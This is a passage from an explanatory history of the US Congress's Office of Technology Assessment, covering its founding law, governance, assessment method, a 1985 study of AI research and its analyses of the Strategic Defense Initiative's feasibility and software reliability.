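# The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), 1972–1995

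## Setting up a technology office that answers to Congress

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of the US Congress that studied the likely effects of new technologies and compared Congress's options for responding, without recommending one. President Nixon signed the law creating it on October 13, 1972. Its governing board first met in April 1973, and the agency received its first funding that November and began work in January 1974. OTA closed on September 29, 1995, after Congress stopped funding it. It published nearly 750 assessments, background papers, case studies and other documents, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). Their subjects included acid rain, tanker safety, police body armor and missile defense.

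Under *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, OTA's main job was to tell Congress early on about the "probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of putting a technology to use. To do this, the office was to trace cause and effect where possible, look for other technical methods and programs that would reach the same goal, estimate and compare the effects of each, and point out where the data were too thin to support the estimates. Technology assessment in this sense means studying a technology's probable good and bad effects to inform a policy decision. Hahn and Chalk (1972), in a guide for members of Congress also titled *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, warned against thinking that an assessment looked only for harms or settled whether anyone should use the technology.

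### Advice from the people asking for the money

By the early 1960s, research and development was taking a growing share of the federal budget, and Congress had to vote on programs that few of its members could evaluate. Most of the experts who explained these programs to Congress worked for the agencies that wanted the funding. Senator Edward Bartlett, an Alaska Democrat, complained in August 1963 that committees relied on the scientists who had thought up a program, "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized." He introduced a bill for a Congressional Office of Science and Technology, which never left committee. The next year, a House staff study suggested making better use of the National Academy of Sciences and hiring more technical people for committee staffs and the Legislative Reference Service, which later became the Congressional Research Service (CRS),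 rather than creating a new agency.

Representative Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on science, research and development, also worried about the side effects of technology. According to Hahn and Chalk, his subcommittee's 1966 report was the first to use the term "technology assessment." Its examples included toxic pesticides, radioactive waste, technological unemployment and computer data banks, and it proposed an early warning system for Congress.

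The economist Larry Ruff objected to that idea, telling the subcommittee in 1970 that human societies were too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even past ones, and that charging polluters a fee would do more good. Critics in industry talked of "technology harassment." Daddario answered that he had no intention of regulating every gadget, and he and his allies began to emphasize a simpler argument: Congress needed its own technical advice, as he said in 1970, "without having to depend almost solely on the Executive Branch." Ruff's doubt about prediction persisted, and the act partly allows for it by calling the impacts "probable" and requiring the office to establish causes only "where possible."

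When the bill reached the House floor in February 1972, Representative Charles Mosher of Ohio, the subcommittee's senior Republican, told colleagues that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies." He wanted Congress to have its own sources so that members could challenge agency witnesses and propose better alternatives. Kunkle (1995) concludes in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that this wish for independent advice did more to create OTA than environmental concern did. The debate supports his conclusion, since the argument that won passage was about the balance of power between the branches.

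Members also asked why the job needed a new agency. Congress already had CRS, which answered research requests from members and committees, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), its auditor. Lester Jayson, who ran the Legislative Reference Service, testified in 1970 that either could reasonably take on technology assessment, and that sharing buildings, administrators and senior staff would save money. H.R. Gross, an Iowa Republican with a reputation for thrift, called the proposal "one more boondoggling board" and asked why GAO could not simply hire the few people needed.

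Mosher replied that GAO examined programs after the fact, while OTA was supposed to look ahead, and that CRS had neither the right kind of competence nor the inclination. His reply did not address Jayson's point about overheads, but Congress partly addressed it by having GAO handle OTA's accounting, personnel and procurement, and by letting CRS lend its services.

Perhaps the better case for a separate office came from Jayson himself. Any serious assessment would be controversial, and CRS had no experience defending its studies in public against interests that wanted to change or suppress them. Doing that work inside CRS could have put at risk the reputation for neutrality on which its ordinary work depended. Congress rejected the cost objection in 1972, but it was repeated in almost the same words when Congress closed OTA.

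### Who would control the office

The bill that came to the House floor would have given OTA an eleven-member board: two senators, two representatives, the head of GAO, the director of CRS, four members of the public appointed by the president, and OTA's own director. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, thought the president would control the four public members and could sway the heads of GAO and CRS. By his count, those six would choose the director, giving the White House seven votes to Congress's four and control of an office created to make Congress more independent of the executive branch.

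Brooks proposed a board made up only of members of Congress. The House accepted his amendment by 29 votes to 19 and then passed the bill by 256 to 118, with Republicans almost evenly split.

He also wanted the majority party to hold three of every five seats, because those with the responsibility needed the authority to act. Mosher argued successfully for equal numbers, to avoid what he called a "Joint Committee type of operation." The final Technology Assessment Board had six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber, with the director as a nonvoting member. A formal recommendation or a subpoena needed a majority of seven votes, and neither party had more than six, so one party could not use the office against the other without support from at least one of the other party's members. This protected the office from capture, but it also let either party block action,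 which created a risk of deadlock.

The chair alternated with each two-year Congress, going to a senator in odd-numbered Congresses and a representative in even-numbered ones. The vice chair always came from the other chamber. The arrangement was presumably meant to keep either chamber from treating OTA as its own staff.

The board appointed the director for six years, the length of three Congresses, but could remove him sooner. The long term offered him some protection from the next election. The power of removal fits Brooks's insistence that Congress could not allow any staff member "to be beyond congressional authority." It outweighed the protection of a long term, since a director who lost the board's confidence had no guarantee of finishing that term.

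Brooks also wanted to deny the director the right to start a study. Senators Edward Kennedy and Warren Magnuson thought a director of real standing would need that freedom. Congress compromised by letting the director begin a study "in consultation with the Board."

Otherwise, a request had to come from the board or the chair of a congressional committee, not from individual members. Mosher explained that OTA's studies would be larger than the questions members sent to the Library of Congress and would deal with major decisions before a committee. The limit kept a small office from being overwhelmed by minor requests and tied each study to people with some power to act on it. The minority party had less power over requests than it had on the board. A chair could request a study on behalf of the committee's senior minority member, but the law gave that member no right to go to OTA directly.

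### Outside experts and official secrets

Daddario's first bill, in 1967, proposed a board of five, all from the public, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*. A 1970 version had seven public members out of thirteen, and the 1971 bill had four out of eleven. Brooks removed the public members, and the act had none. Witnesses at the Senate hearings in March 1972 worried that the board would lose touch with outside expertise. Congress responded by creating a Technology Assessment Advisory Council, which consisted of the heads of GAO and CRS and ten citizens chosen by the board for their scientific, administrative or public work.

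The law's wording left the council weak. The council was to review OTA's activities and findings "upon request by the Board," and the board soon showed that it felt little obligation to ask. In February 1974 Kennedy, the board's first chair, proposed a study of generic drugs to help his health subcommittee settle a dispute between manufacturers and government experts. The council was not due to meet for another month. Senator Ernest Hollings called it ridiculous to wait, Daddario (by then OTA's director) gave way, and OTA's first assessment went ahead without the council's advice. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, then president of the California Institute of Technology, resigned in 1975, which Kunkle attributes to the council's shrinking role. Anyone copying the design would need to give such a council some right to offer advice without being asked.

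Control of the board alone did not resolve the other half of Bartlett's complaint, because the agency running a federal program held the facts about it. Congress therefore required every executive department and agency to give OTA information, estimates, statistics and technical help on request. The act set no penalty for refusing, but it let the board issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Brooks's amendment had earlier taken that power away from the office.

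OTA could hire contractors, set up task forces and borrow staff from other agencies, but it could not run laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. The ban held down costs and probably also helped keep OTA independent, because an office with test facilities would have had its own research programs to defend, the conflict of interest Bartlett had described. But OTA therefore had to rely on other people's measurements, which made the right to demand data important when only one agency held them.

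### Directors, money and staff

Four people ran OTA:

| Director | Years | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Emilio Daddario | to 1977 | Former chair of the House subcommittee that wrote the first bills |
| Russell Peterson | 1978–79 | Former governor of Delaware |
| John Gibbons | 1979–93 | Physicist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Roger Herdman | 1993 to closure | Former vice president of the Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center |

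The board had equal numbers of members from each party, but choosing a new director still raised suspicions of patronage. When Daddario left, critics accused Kennedy of trying to put a longtime aide into the job. The aide, who was already on OTA's staff, withdrew and later resigned.

Peterson, an active environmentalist, wanted OTA to bring ideas to Congress from outside, and one of his first acts was to draw up his own list of priority topics. The board disliked this, and he lasted about a year. According to Kunkle, the episode nearly ended the office, and many insiders saw his successor, Gibbons, as its last chance. Gibbons ended cost overruns, surveyed committees each year about what they needed, and stayed fourteen years. Kunkle argues that OTA survived by keeping close to what committees asked for, but that this also made it look more like CRS, so it became harder to explain why Congress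 needed both.

The office was always small. Its funding rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Much of that rise was inflation. In 2019 dollars, the budget grew from $8.6 million to a peak of $35.1 million in fiscal 1992, then fell to $33.4 million in fiscal 1995. OTA described itself as about a twentieth the size of GAO.

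Figures for OTA's staff size differ, which matters to anyone using them to decide how large a new office should be. In its yearly spending laws, Congress capped the number of "staff employees" at 130 from fiscal 1978, 139 in fiscal 1984, and 143 from fiscal 1985 until OTA closed. Federal budget documents reported 143 people through fiscal 1991, then 193 the next year and 210 the year after, though the cap had not changed. The Congressional Research Service thinks OTA may have started including contractors in the count.

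OTA's *The Assessment Process*, which Princeton University keeps online, puts the agency's staff at about 200. Two-thirds were researchers, and about 40 percent of those researchers held temporary appointments for particular studies. Without these roughly 53 temporary researchers, the staff would number about 147, close to the cap. Both figures could be right if the cap excluded temporary staff, though the near match doesn't prove that it did. The larger figure is the better guide for planning because it is closer to the number of people the work required.

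### A law still on the books

Congress never repealed the 1972 act. The section creating the office appears in the U.S. Code's *Office of Technology Assessment* (2023) and in *Title 2, §472*, PolicyRisk's reprint of the text for the current Congress. OTA's obligation to file an annual report ended in May 2000, according to the editorial notes on CustomsMobile.

Congress would therefore need no new authorizing law to restart the office, but it would have to fund it through an ordinary spending act. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would each appoint six members to the board. The board would then choose a director and the ten public members of the advisory council. The board appointments are not automatic. In the Congress that took office in January 1995, the House never formally appointed its six members, and the senators served as OTA's board until it closed.

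## Making an assessment, from request to published report

A full OTA assessment took one to two years, and OTA produced 20 to 30 a year. Richard Sclove, a critic of OTA who favors public participation in technology policy, estimated in the Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010) that each usually cost between $700,000 and $1.4 million. The money paid for a small staff team, outside contractors and several rounds of criticism from reviewers who did not have to agree with the result.

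### From request to release

Most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member, and many had backing from more than one committee. According to Princeton University's account of the process, OTA's staff then checked whether the agency had the resources and could supply useful information, and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. The director took proposals to the Technology Assessment Board, which decided whether to go ahead.

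The test of bipartisan interest went beyond what the law required. It gave OTA a reason to decline studies that one party wanted to use against the other, but it probably also delayed studies of subjects that only one party had noticed.

To avoid duplicating work, OTA's staff met regularly with their counterparts at CRS, GAO and the Congressional Budget Office, and the four agencies published a list of their current projects every two weeks.

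Once the board approved a study, OTA put together a team for it. Temporary research posts let OTA hire specialists for a single study. Contractors analyzed data and wrote case studies. In 1979 Senate appropriators raised allegations that many OTA contracts had run over budget or past their deadlines. According to the Congressional Research Service, OTA replied that it brought contractors in early to help define a study and had to amend their contracts as the scope changed. An office that works this way should set aside money for a second round of contracts.

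Each major study had an advisory panel of experts and people with an interest in the outcome. The panel met two or three times. Its members suggested other approaches, read working documents and criticized the draft report. Separate workshops dealt with narrower technical questions.

OTA staff and outside experts then reviewed the full draft. In its last year or so, the agency was also introducing "shadow panels" and "project kibitzers," colleagues who commented on a project from start to finish. After the director approved the report, the board reviewed it and authorized its release. The requesting committee received it first, every member of Congress got a summary, and then OTA released the report to the public. The Government Printing Office sold 48,000 copies of OTA reports in 1980.

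### Panels that did not have to agree

OTA chose panel members for the range of their views and did not try to bring them to agreement. The staff kept full responsibility for the report's conclusions.

Panelists who only have to criticize can be blunt, and they have less reason to fight over the wording of a conclusion that does not carry their names. A committee that has to agree tends to settle on what its most reluctant member will sign. OTA also heard each side's objections before publication, when it could still answer them or include them in the report. The drawback was that no group of eminent people endorsed the findings, so when someone attacked a report, OTA had to defend it with its staff's work and the reviews.

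The National Academies, the private nonprofit bodies that advise the government on science, generally bring experts together to produce a consensus recommendation. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that this serves a different purpose from giving Congress a trustworthy account of its options, with the pros and cons of each. Many members "do not want to be told what to do," he wrote, and would prefer such an account. Sclove quotes Peter Blair, a division director at the Academies, conceding that their process was less well equipped for policy choices that depend on value judgments, where experts may never reach consensus.

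A consensus of leading scientists probably carries more weight than a list of options when evidence can settle the question. But Congress often has to choose between goals, such as cheaper energy and cleaner air, and technical experts have no special authority to make that choice.

OTA therefore ended its studies by comparing policy options for Congress without recommending one. This also protected the agency, because a recommendation would have put it on one side of a vote. OTA worked for committees led by both parties, under a board split equally between them. According to a tribute in OTA's last annual report, the staff took pride when both sides of a dispute cited the same study, as happened with the North American Free Trade Agreement and Oregon's Medicaid program.

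But a report that both sides can quote is not necessarily useful. A former OTA project director complained in 1993 that the agency's policy analysis was often too "safe" because the staff did not take risks. The staff also chose which options to list, so a member of Congress who relied on the report might never hear of one they had left out.

### A study of computing research

OTA's *Information Technology R&D* (1985), for example, began with a request from the House Committee on Science and Technology, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and the latter's telecommunications subcommittee. The government had just broken up AT&T's telephone monopoly, whose profits had supported Bell Laboratories, and Japan was challenging American computer makers. The committees wanted to know whether American research was still healthy.

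The field was too large to cover in full, so OTA chose four case studies: computer architecture, fiber optics, software engineering and artificial intelligence. Together they included hardware and software, computers and communications, and both long-term goals and products already on sale.

The project had a director by November 1982 and the report came out in February 1985, so the work took at least 27 months, longer than OTA's usual range. The first project director left the post about halfway through. Roger Noll, an economist at Stanford University, chaired an advisory panel of 16, which included people from IBM, AT&T Bell Laboratories, RCA, CBS and several universities. OTA held five workshops, hired 11 contractors and thanked more than 70 outside reviewers and contributors, among them staff of CRS, GAO and the British and French embassies.

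OTA's own statistics differ on how many outsiders served on its panels and workshops each year. The account at Princeton University gives nearly 5,000, but in the last annual report the board's chairman, Representative Amo Houghton, counted at least several hundred a year, and as many as 1,500 in some years. The lists in the 1985 study show about 80 places on its panel and workshops, and OTA started roughly 20 projects a year. If the study was typical, that makes about 1,600 places a year, close to Houghton's upper figure. The Princeton figure probably also includes reviewers and people the staff only consulted.

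The section on software shows how OTA handled disagreement. Software had become the main cost of large computer systems, and experts disagreed about why it improved so slowly. Some thought designers were failing to apply existing theory, which suggested a need for closer work between universities and industry and perhaps some large shared laboratories. Others thought the basic theory was still missing, which suggested a need for more federal money for long-term research. OTA's *Introduction and Summary* set out both views and what each implied, and left the choice to Congress.

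They were less neutral about research funding. On AI, the same chapter concludes that "steady long-term support is required." Few people at the workshops had reason to object, since most of them did such research, paid for it or sold the results. This resembles Senator Bartlett's earlier complaint about scientists advising on their own funding. OTA's panels included people from outside the executive branch, but even members chosen for their differing views could share an interest in a bigger budget.

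### What OTA found about AI in 1985

OTA's AI case study appears in the third chapter, *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*. It describes a field that had gone through several waves of optimism and disappointment since the 1950s, and attributes this pattern to methods that worked on small problems but became impossibly slow as researchers gave their programs more information and more realistic situations. They slowed because the number of possible paths to a given fact grew exponentially with a program's store of knowledge.

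After about 25 years of research, three kinds of product had reached the market:

- Expert systems applied "if-then" rules, drawn from interviews with specialists, to tasks such as diagnosing lung disease.
- Natural language programs let people question a database in ordinary English.
- Vision systems inspected goods and guided robots in factories.

OTA was cautious about what these products could do. An expert system could hold fewer than 2,000 rules, usually took longer than a competent human expert, and worked only on tasks that required no common sense. Four of the ten representative systems in the chapter were in routine use. A robot cart at Stanford could find its way through a simple environment at three to five meters an hour.

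The Defense Department supplied nearly 80 percent of direct federal funding for information technology research. For AI alone, OTA estimated that the three military funders provided about 70 percent of a total of roughly $30 million a year.

The largest of the three, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), had just announced a program called Strategic Computing. The agency planned to spend $600 million over five years on unmanned vehicles, automated assistants for pilots and systems to help commanders manage battles, and it wanted to demonstrate significant military capabilities within ten years. OTA judged these applications to be far beyond what any existing system could do. It argued that DARPA's plan depended on scientific breakthroughs that no one could schedule, whereas the atomic bomb and the moon landing had mainly been engineering problems.

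The workshop was useful here because it produced judgments that Congress would have been less likely to hear from an agency witness defending a budget request. OTA cited one participant, DARPA's own program manager Ronald Ohlander, for the view that some of the goals were "extremely ambitious." Another participant, Marvin Denicoff of the computer company Thinking Machines, called current work "primitive in relation to the problems" that an unmanned vehicle would face in combat.

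OTA also worried about a shortage of researchers. The leading universities had about 60 faculty members in the three subfields with the most commercial and military promise. They produced some 30 PhDs a year, and half of them went to industry. Companies were hiring the professors too. Strategic Computing would roughly quadruple federal spending on AI and related hardware, but universities could not quickly turn that money into more people to teach the next generation. OTA expected research with no immediate commercial or military value to suffer.

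### How the AI findings held up

OTA warned that if AI failed to meet high short-term expectations, funders might withdraw abruptly. They did so within a few years. Sales of specialized AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s, many buyers gave up on expert systems, and DARPA cut back its AI spending.

OTA's judgment about military vehicles also held for a long time. OTA had said only that the timing of the necessary breakthroughs was unpredictable, which was a safer claim than either DARPA's ten-year schedule or a prediction that the vehicles would never work. The ten years passed, and driverless cars did not become an ordinary service on city streets until decades later. Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week ("Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...", Fortune, November 2026).

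The technical outlook has proved less accurate. OTA correctly identified common sense and learning from experience as the main things missing, but it expected progress to depend mainly on better ways to write knowledge down as facts, rules and relationships. Today's language models instead learn from enormous amounts of text. OTA was right that parallel processors would be essential, but it had hoped for chips that manipulated symbols, and the successful ones do arithmetic on large arrays of numbers.

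The report's account of who pays for research is also out of date. In 1985 industry looked to the federal government to fund long-term research and to universities to carry it out. OTA put the 1983 market for AI products at $66 million to $75 million, and noted that many experts thought even this used too broad a definition. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026). The movement of researchers into industry that OTA described has gone much further, and companies now build the most capable systems.

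A member of Congress who read the case study in 1985 would have gotten sound advice about the next five or ten years, which was to expect some useful narrow products, distrust the military timetable and keep funding basic research when the excitement faded. The study was a much weaker guide to how AI would eventually succeed. That is a reasonable result for an office whose job was to inform decisions already before Congress, but it suggests that such an office should revisit fast-moving subjects often.

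### Tracing a report's effect on law

An OTA report's effect on what Congress did is harder to show. One of the better cases is *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties*, published in October 1985, which found that the law gave electronic mail little clear protection against interception. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited that finding the next year in its report on the bill that became the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which extended federal wiretapping law to electronic messages. The citation is good evidence that lawmakers used OTA's work, but not that the bill would have failed without it.

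The evidence that OTA's work on computers in schools influenced policy is weaker. In a tribute to the agency the day before it closed, Houghton credited this work with shifting education policy toward supporting teachers as the best way to get value from classroom technology, but he named no law or program that resulted.

OTA also claimed large savings. Sclove reports that OTA documented one study that helped the government save more than $500 million, enough to cover OTA's budget for more than a decade, and another that helped save about $85 million. Even if these figures are right, other people's work must have contributed to those decisions, so OTA cannot take credit for the whole saving. A new office could prove its value more easily if it recorded, at the time, which committee used which finding and for what.

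### Hidden values and missing laypeople

Anyone assessing a technology has to decide which of its effects matter. Sclove argues that OTA made these decisions without admitting it. Its analysts judged technologies by their efficiency and their effects on economic growth, health, the environment and national security. He thinks people in Washington shared these standards so widely that they stopped seeing them as values. He believes every assessment involves value judgments, but he faults OTA for not stating its own and for neglecting other considerations, such as a technology's effect on democracy or community life.

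The 1985 computing report only partly supports his view. Its summary lists six goals of federal research policy, including defense, economic growth, social needs and national prestige, and acknowledges that they may compete. Readers could therefore see the standards used in the assessment. The AI case study also mentions the replacement of skilled workers, the danger of relying on automated systems and the effect of intelligent machines on how people see themselves, but it gives these questions only a few sentences and no analysis. It discusses whether unmanned tanks are feasible, but not whether the army ought to have them.

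Sclove's other main criticism is that OTA consulted organized groups but had no regular way to hear from ordinary people. He imagines a past study of the technologies that shaped American suburbs, such as the private car and home air conditioning. A consumer advocate on the panel would have asked about price and safety, a union official about wages, and an environmentalist about pollution, but probably no one would have asked whether these technologies would lead neighbors to stop talking to each other.

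Sclove points to Denmark as an alternative. In the late 1980s the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, began to hold "consensus conferences." It chose about 15 volunteers who had no special knowledge of the subject and roughly matched the makeup of the population. They spent two weekends preparing, then questioned experts at a four-day public meeting and wrote an advisory report. Sclove says that early conferences influenced parliament to limit the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance. He estimates that such citizen exercises take two to twelve months, well under OTA's usual two years. They can move faster partly because they rely on existing expert studies, so they could not have replaced OTA's work.

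Former OTA staff have disputed the charge. One called it "outrageous" and said the agency's process "was nothing if not participatory," according to the Congressional Research Service. Another, Fred Wood, described public participation as a bedrock principle but conceded that it took time, could fall short of full balance and left some people unsatisfied.

OTA's record gives the defenders some support, because it shows that the agency could reach well beyond experts. Nearly 15,000 people took part in a study of offshore energy development in the mid-1970s, and about 800 African farmers and herders later contributed to an evaluation of the African Development Foundation, a US-funded aid body. But Sclove's point is specifically about a representative group of laypeople who study a question together and reach their own judgment, which OTA never made a regular part of its method. None of the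 16 members of the 1985 panel is listed as coming from a labor union or a consumer group, or as an ordinary citizen.

A citizen panel would probably have added little to the case study on fiber optics. On AI, it might have pressed OTA to say more about lost jobs and unmanned weapons.

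## Judging a disputed weapons program: missile defense and arms control

In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." The next year the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars." The idea was to shoot down Soviet missiles and their warheads at several points along their half-hour flight, partly with weapons in orbit.

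SDI was a harder subject for OTA than computing research. The president had committed himself to it, many opponents had already made up their minds, and most people who knew the technical details worked for the Pentagon, its laboratories or its contractors.

### Carter's paper on beam weapons

OTA's first study of SDI was *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became secretary of defense. The paper concentrated on lasers, particle beams and other weapons that would hit a missile while its engines were still burning. At that stage a missile is hot, easy to see and fairly fragile, and one hit can destroy as many as ten warheads.

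But the engines burn for only a few minutes, about five on the Soviet SS-18 and about three on the American MX. Pentagon studies had found that a missile the size of the MX could finish its burn in less than a minute, while still inside the atmosphere, if it carried 25 percent less payload. Some beams cannot penetrate the atmosphere, so the Soviets could escape much of the defense by redesigning their missiles this way.

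Carter concluded that the chance of a perfect or near-perfect defense was "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it. He left open whether a partial defense would be worth having. In his view, engineers would have to not only build the beam weapons but also combine them into a system that could survive an attack and would cost no more than the Soviet measures to defeat it.

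### The 1985 reports

The Technology Assessment Board ordered a full assessment in March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out, at the request of the House Armed Services Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) found that the survival of the American population "appears impossible to achieve if the Soviets are determined to deny it." A few warheads can destroy a society, so a defense of cities has to be nearly perfect, while a defense of missile silos does not. OTA added that the Reagan administration appeared to agree, although many people had understood the president to promise a shield over the whole country.

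Much of the remaining dispute was about cost. SDI's supporters thought defenses might become cheaper than the extra missiles needed to overcome them, which would give the Soviets good reason to negotiate their missiles away. Opponents expected the Soviets to build more missiles instead, and worried that a mediocre defense would give an advantage to whoever attacked first, since it might stop the few missiles the other side had left to fire back.

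OTA did not decide between them, but it reported that it could find no one with a plausible plan for the two countries to reduce their missiles and build up defenses together.

A companion report, *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control*, covered threats to satellites. The two subjects overlapped because a satellite is easier to hit than a rising missile. Beam weapons would therefore probably be useful against satellites first, as Carter had pointed out. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned space-based missile defenses but allowed research on them. A new treaty limiting antisatellite weapons could have restricted that research at an earlier stage.

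### What the first phase of SDI could stop

Congress as a whole, rather than OTA's staff or a single committee, chose the subject of the next study. In a spending act for fiscal 1986, Congress directed OTA to examine whether SDI was feasible and whether it could survive an attack by an enemy with similar technology. The conference report on the bill added the question of whether anyone could write the software.

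The 18-member advisory panel included executives from Hughes Aircraft, Honeywell and McDonnell Douglas, and scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories. One of those scientists, O'Dean Judd, became SDIO's chief scientist before the report came out. The panel also included David Parnas, a computer scientist who had argued publicly that no one could make SDI's software trustworthy, and Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for Safeguard's software, part of an earlier American missile defense.

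By then SDIO planned to deploy its system in three phases. The first would have hundreds of satellites, each carrying about ten small rockets to hit rising missiles, and thousands of ground-based rockets to hit warheads in space. OTA judged in *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988) that the United States might be able to deploy this phase between 1995 and 2000 if research and production went extraordinarily fast. The first-phase system might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the warheads in a Soviet attack.

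The range was wide because so much depended on the Soviet response. OTA was particularly worried about nuclear-armed rockets, which the Soviets could have in large numbers by the mid-1990s and could use to destroy the satellites. SDIO answered that it could protect the satellites by combining measures such as shielding, evasive maneuvers and shooting back. But OTA found that SDIO had not seriously studied what would happen if both countries had similar defenses in orbit and each might gain by attacking the other's first.

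SDIO also argued that the share of warheads destroyed understated the system's value. The satellites would thin out the attack at random. Sensors would then determine where the remaining warheads were going, and the ground-based rockets would first defend the valuable targets with the fewest warheads coming at them. SDIO called this "adaptive preferential defense."

OTA illustrated the tactic with 2,000 warheads attacking 1,000 targets. The attacker aims one warhead at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defense has 1,000 interceptors that never miss.

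If the defense assigns its interceptors at random, each warhead has a one-in-two chance of being stopped. Half of the 500 targets facing one warhead, or 250, survive. A target facing three warheads survives only if the defense stops all three, a one-in-eight chance, which adds about 62 targets for a total of about 312. If the defense instead protects the least-attacked targets first, 500 interceptors save all 500 targets facing one warhead. The other 500 interceptors, assigned three to a target, save 166 more, for a total of 666.

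OTA warned that the defense would waste many interceptors if it could not tell warheads from decoys, but its example included no decoys. The second and third rows below extend OTA's arithmetic and are not its own figures. They assume that each decoy looks identical to its warhead and flies toward the same target.

| Decoys per warhead | Targets saved by random defense | Targets saved by defending the least-attacked first |
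|---|---|---|
| None | 312 | 666 |
| One | 133 | 500 |
| Nine | 25 | 100 |

With one decoy per warhead, there are 4,000 objects, and a random defense stops only a quarter of them. That saves 125 of the targets facing one warhead and about 8 of those facing three. The selective defense now needs two interceptors for each target facing one warhead, so it uses all 1,000 interceptors to save 500 targets.

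Choosing carefully which targets to defend is still much better than defending at random, but the defense saves fewer targets as the attacker adds decoys. SDIO's case therefore depended on sensors that could tell real warheads from decoys, and no one had yet shown that sensors could do this. OTA noted that very little SDI money had gone into building and testing decoys to find out.

Even if it worked, the tactic would mainly be useful for defending missile silos and command posts. An attacker can aim at many points in a city, and protecting a third or half of them would probably not save the city.

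### Why OTA doubted the software

OTA's most controversial finding was about software. People could put a missile defense system on alert, but once a battle began, computers would have to track hundreds of thousands of objects and assign weapons to thousands of targets. If one kind of sensor or weapon failed, another might compensate, but nothing could make up for a failure of the software coordinating them all.

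Both sides in the debate agreed that such a large program would contain errors. Testing could not find them all, because even simple programs have too many possible inputs to try. John Shore, a panel member, had calculated that checking every sum on an eight-digit calculator, at one per second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

Mathematical proof would not remove the problem either, because it shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. A missile defense specification would depend on Soviet weapons and tactics that the programmers could only guess at.

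Other complex systems had become dependable because engineers found and fixed their errors in everyday use. Designers of AT&T's telephone switching systems told Congress that, even after rigorous testing, their software had about one error per thousand lines when first installed. They could reroute calls while they fixed the errors. A missile defense would first be used for real in a nuclear war, when engineers would have no time to fix its errors.

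Simulated battles could help, but engineers normally check a simulation against real events. No one had data from a mass missile attack amid nuclear explosions or knew what countermeasures the Soviets would use.

The software would also have to keep changing as the Soviets found new ways to defeat the system, which would give them some control over how often the United States had to revise and retest it. Changes introduce errors, and in an old and complex program they eventually introduce more than they remove.

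OTA compared SDI with Safeguard and the telephone network on seven features that help make software dependable. It could not yet judge whether SDI would have a simple design or a disciplined development process. These were its answers on the other five:

| Feature | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use | Yes | No | No |
| Predictable conditions | Yes | No | No |
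| Failures that do little harm | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that change little | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similar earlier systems to learn from | Yes | Yes | No |

OTA concluded that the missile defense system had a "significant probability" of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of 90 percent or more of expected performance, so a system designed to stop 10,000 warheads would stop 1,000 at most. OTA admitted that the threshold was arbitrary.

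SDIO replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. The military had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defense system without testing either as a complete system. OTA acknowledged that nuclear deterrence already relied on missiles that no one had used in a war. But the comparison with Minuteman is weak, because test-firing one missile provides a good deal of evidence about the others, but shooting one down provides little evidence about whether a defense could stop thousands.

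SDIO's better answer was decentralization. In 1985 its advisers, the Eastport Study Group, had proposed dividing the system into many largely independent units. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) developed this argument and accused OTA and other critics of assuming that one huge central program would run everything. It pointed to "Brilliant Pebbles," a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer, so that the programs would be simpler and one failure would not bring down the rest.

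OTA had considered decentralization. It agreed that less coordination among units could make the software more dependable, but warned that each unit would have to do more by itself. Thousands of interceptors running the same program could also share the same error.

The Heritage Foundation added that simulations would test the computer realistically, because it cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one. The foundation was right about the computer, but OTA doubted whether the people designing the simulation knew what a real attack would look like.

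The United States never deployed the system, so no one can say whether OTA was right about the risk of failure. OTA had a much stronger case that the risk would be very hard to rule out before a war, and SDIO did not refute it.

### How "significant" became "likely"

The press obtained the findings before OTA published them. In April 1988, the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that OTA had concluded the system "likely would" fail catastrophically. OTA's director, John Gibbons, and the head of SDIO, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, objected in a joint letter to the *Washington Post* that a significant probability was not the same as a likelihood.

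In *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Holmes (1988) quoted the letter and then made the opposite mistake, calling the chances of failure "remote." OTA had explained that by "significant" it meant "large enough to take seriously."

OTA gave no number because it thought there was no sound way to calculate one. But without a number, each side could read the phrase as it liked. A rough range, clearly labeled as a judgment, would have been harder to distort.

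### The chapters the Pentagon withheld

OTA delivered a classified version of the report to Congress at the end of August 1987. It then spent months trying to agree with the Defense Department on what it could make public. SDIO helped revise the text, and the two agencies agreed that the whole revised version was unclassified.

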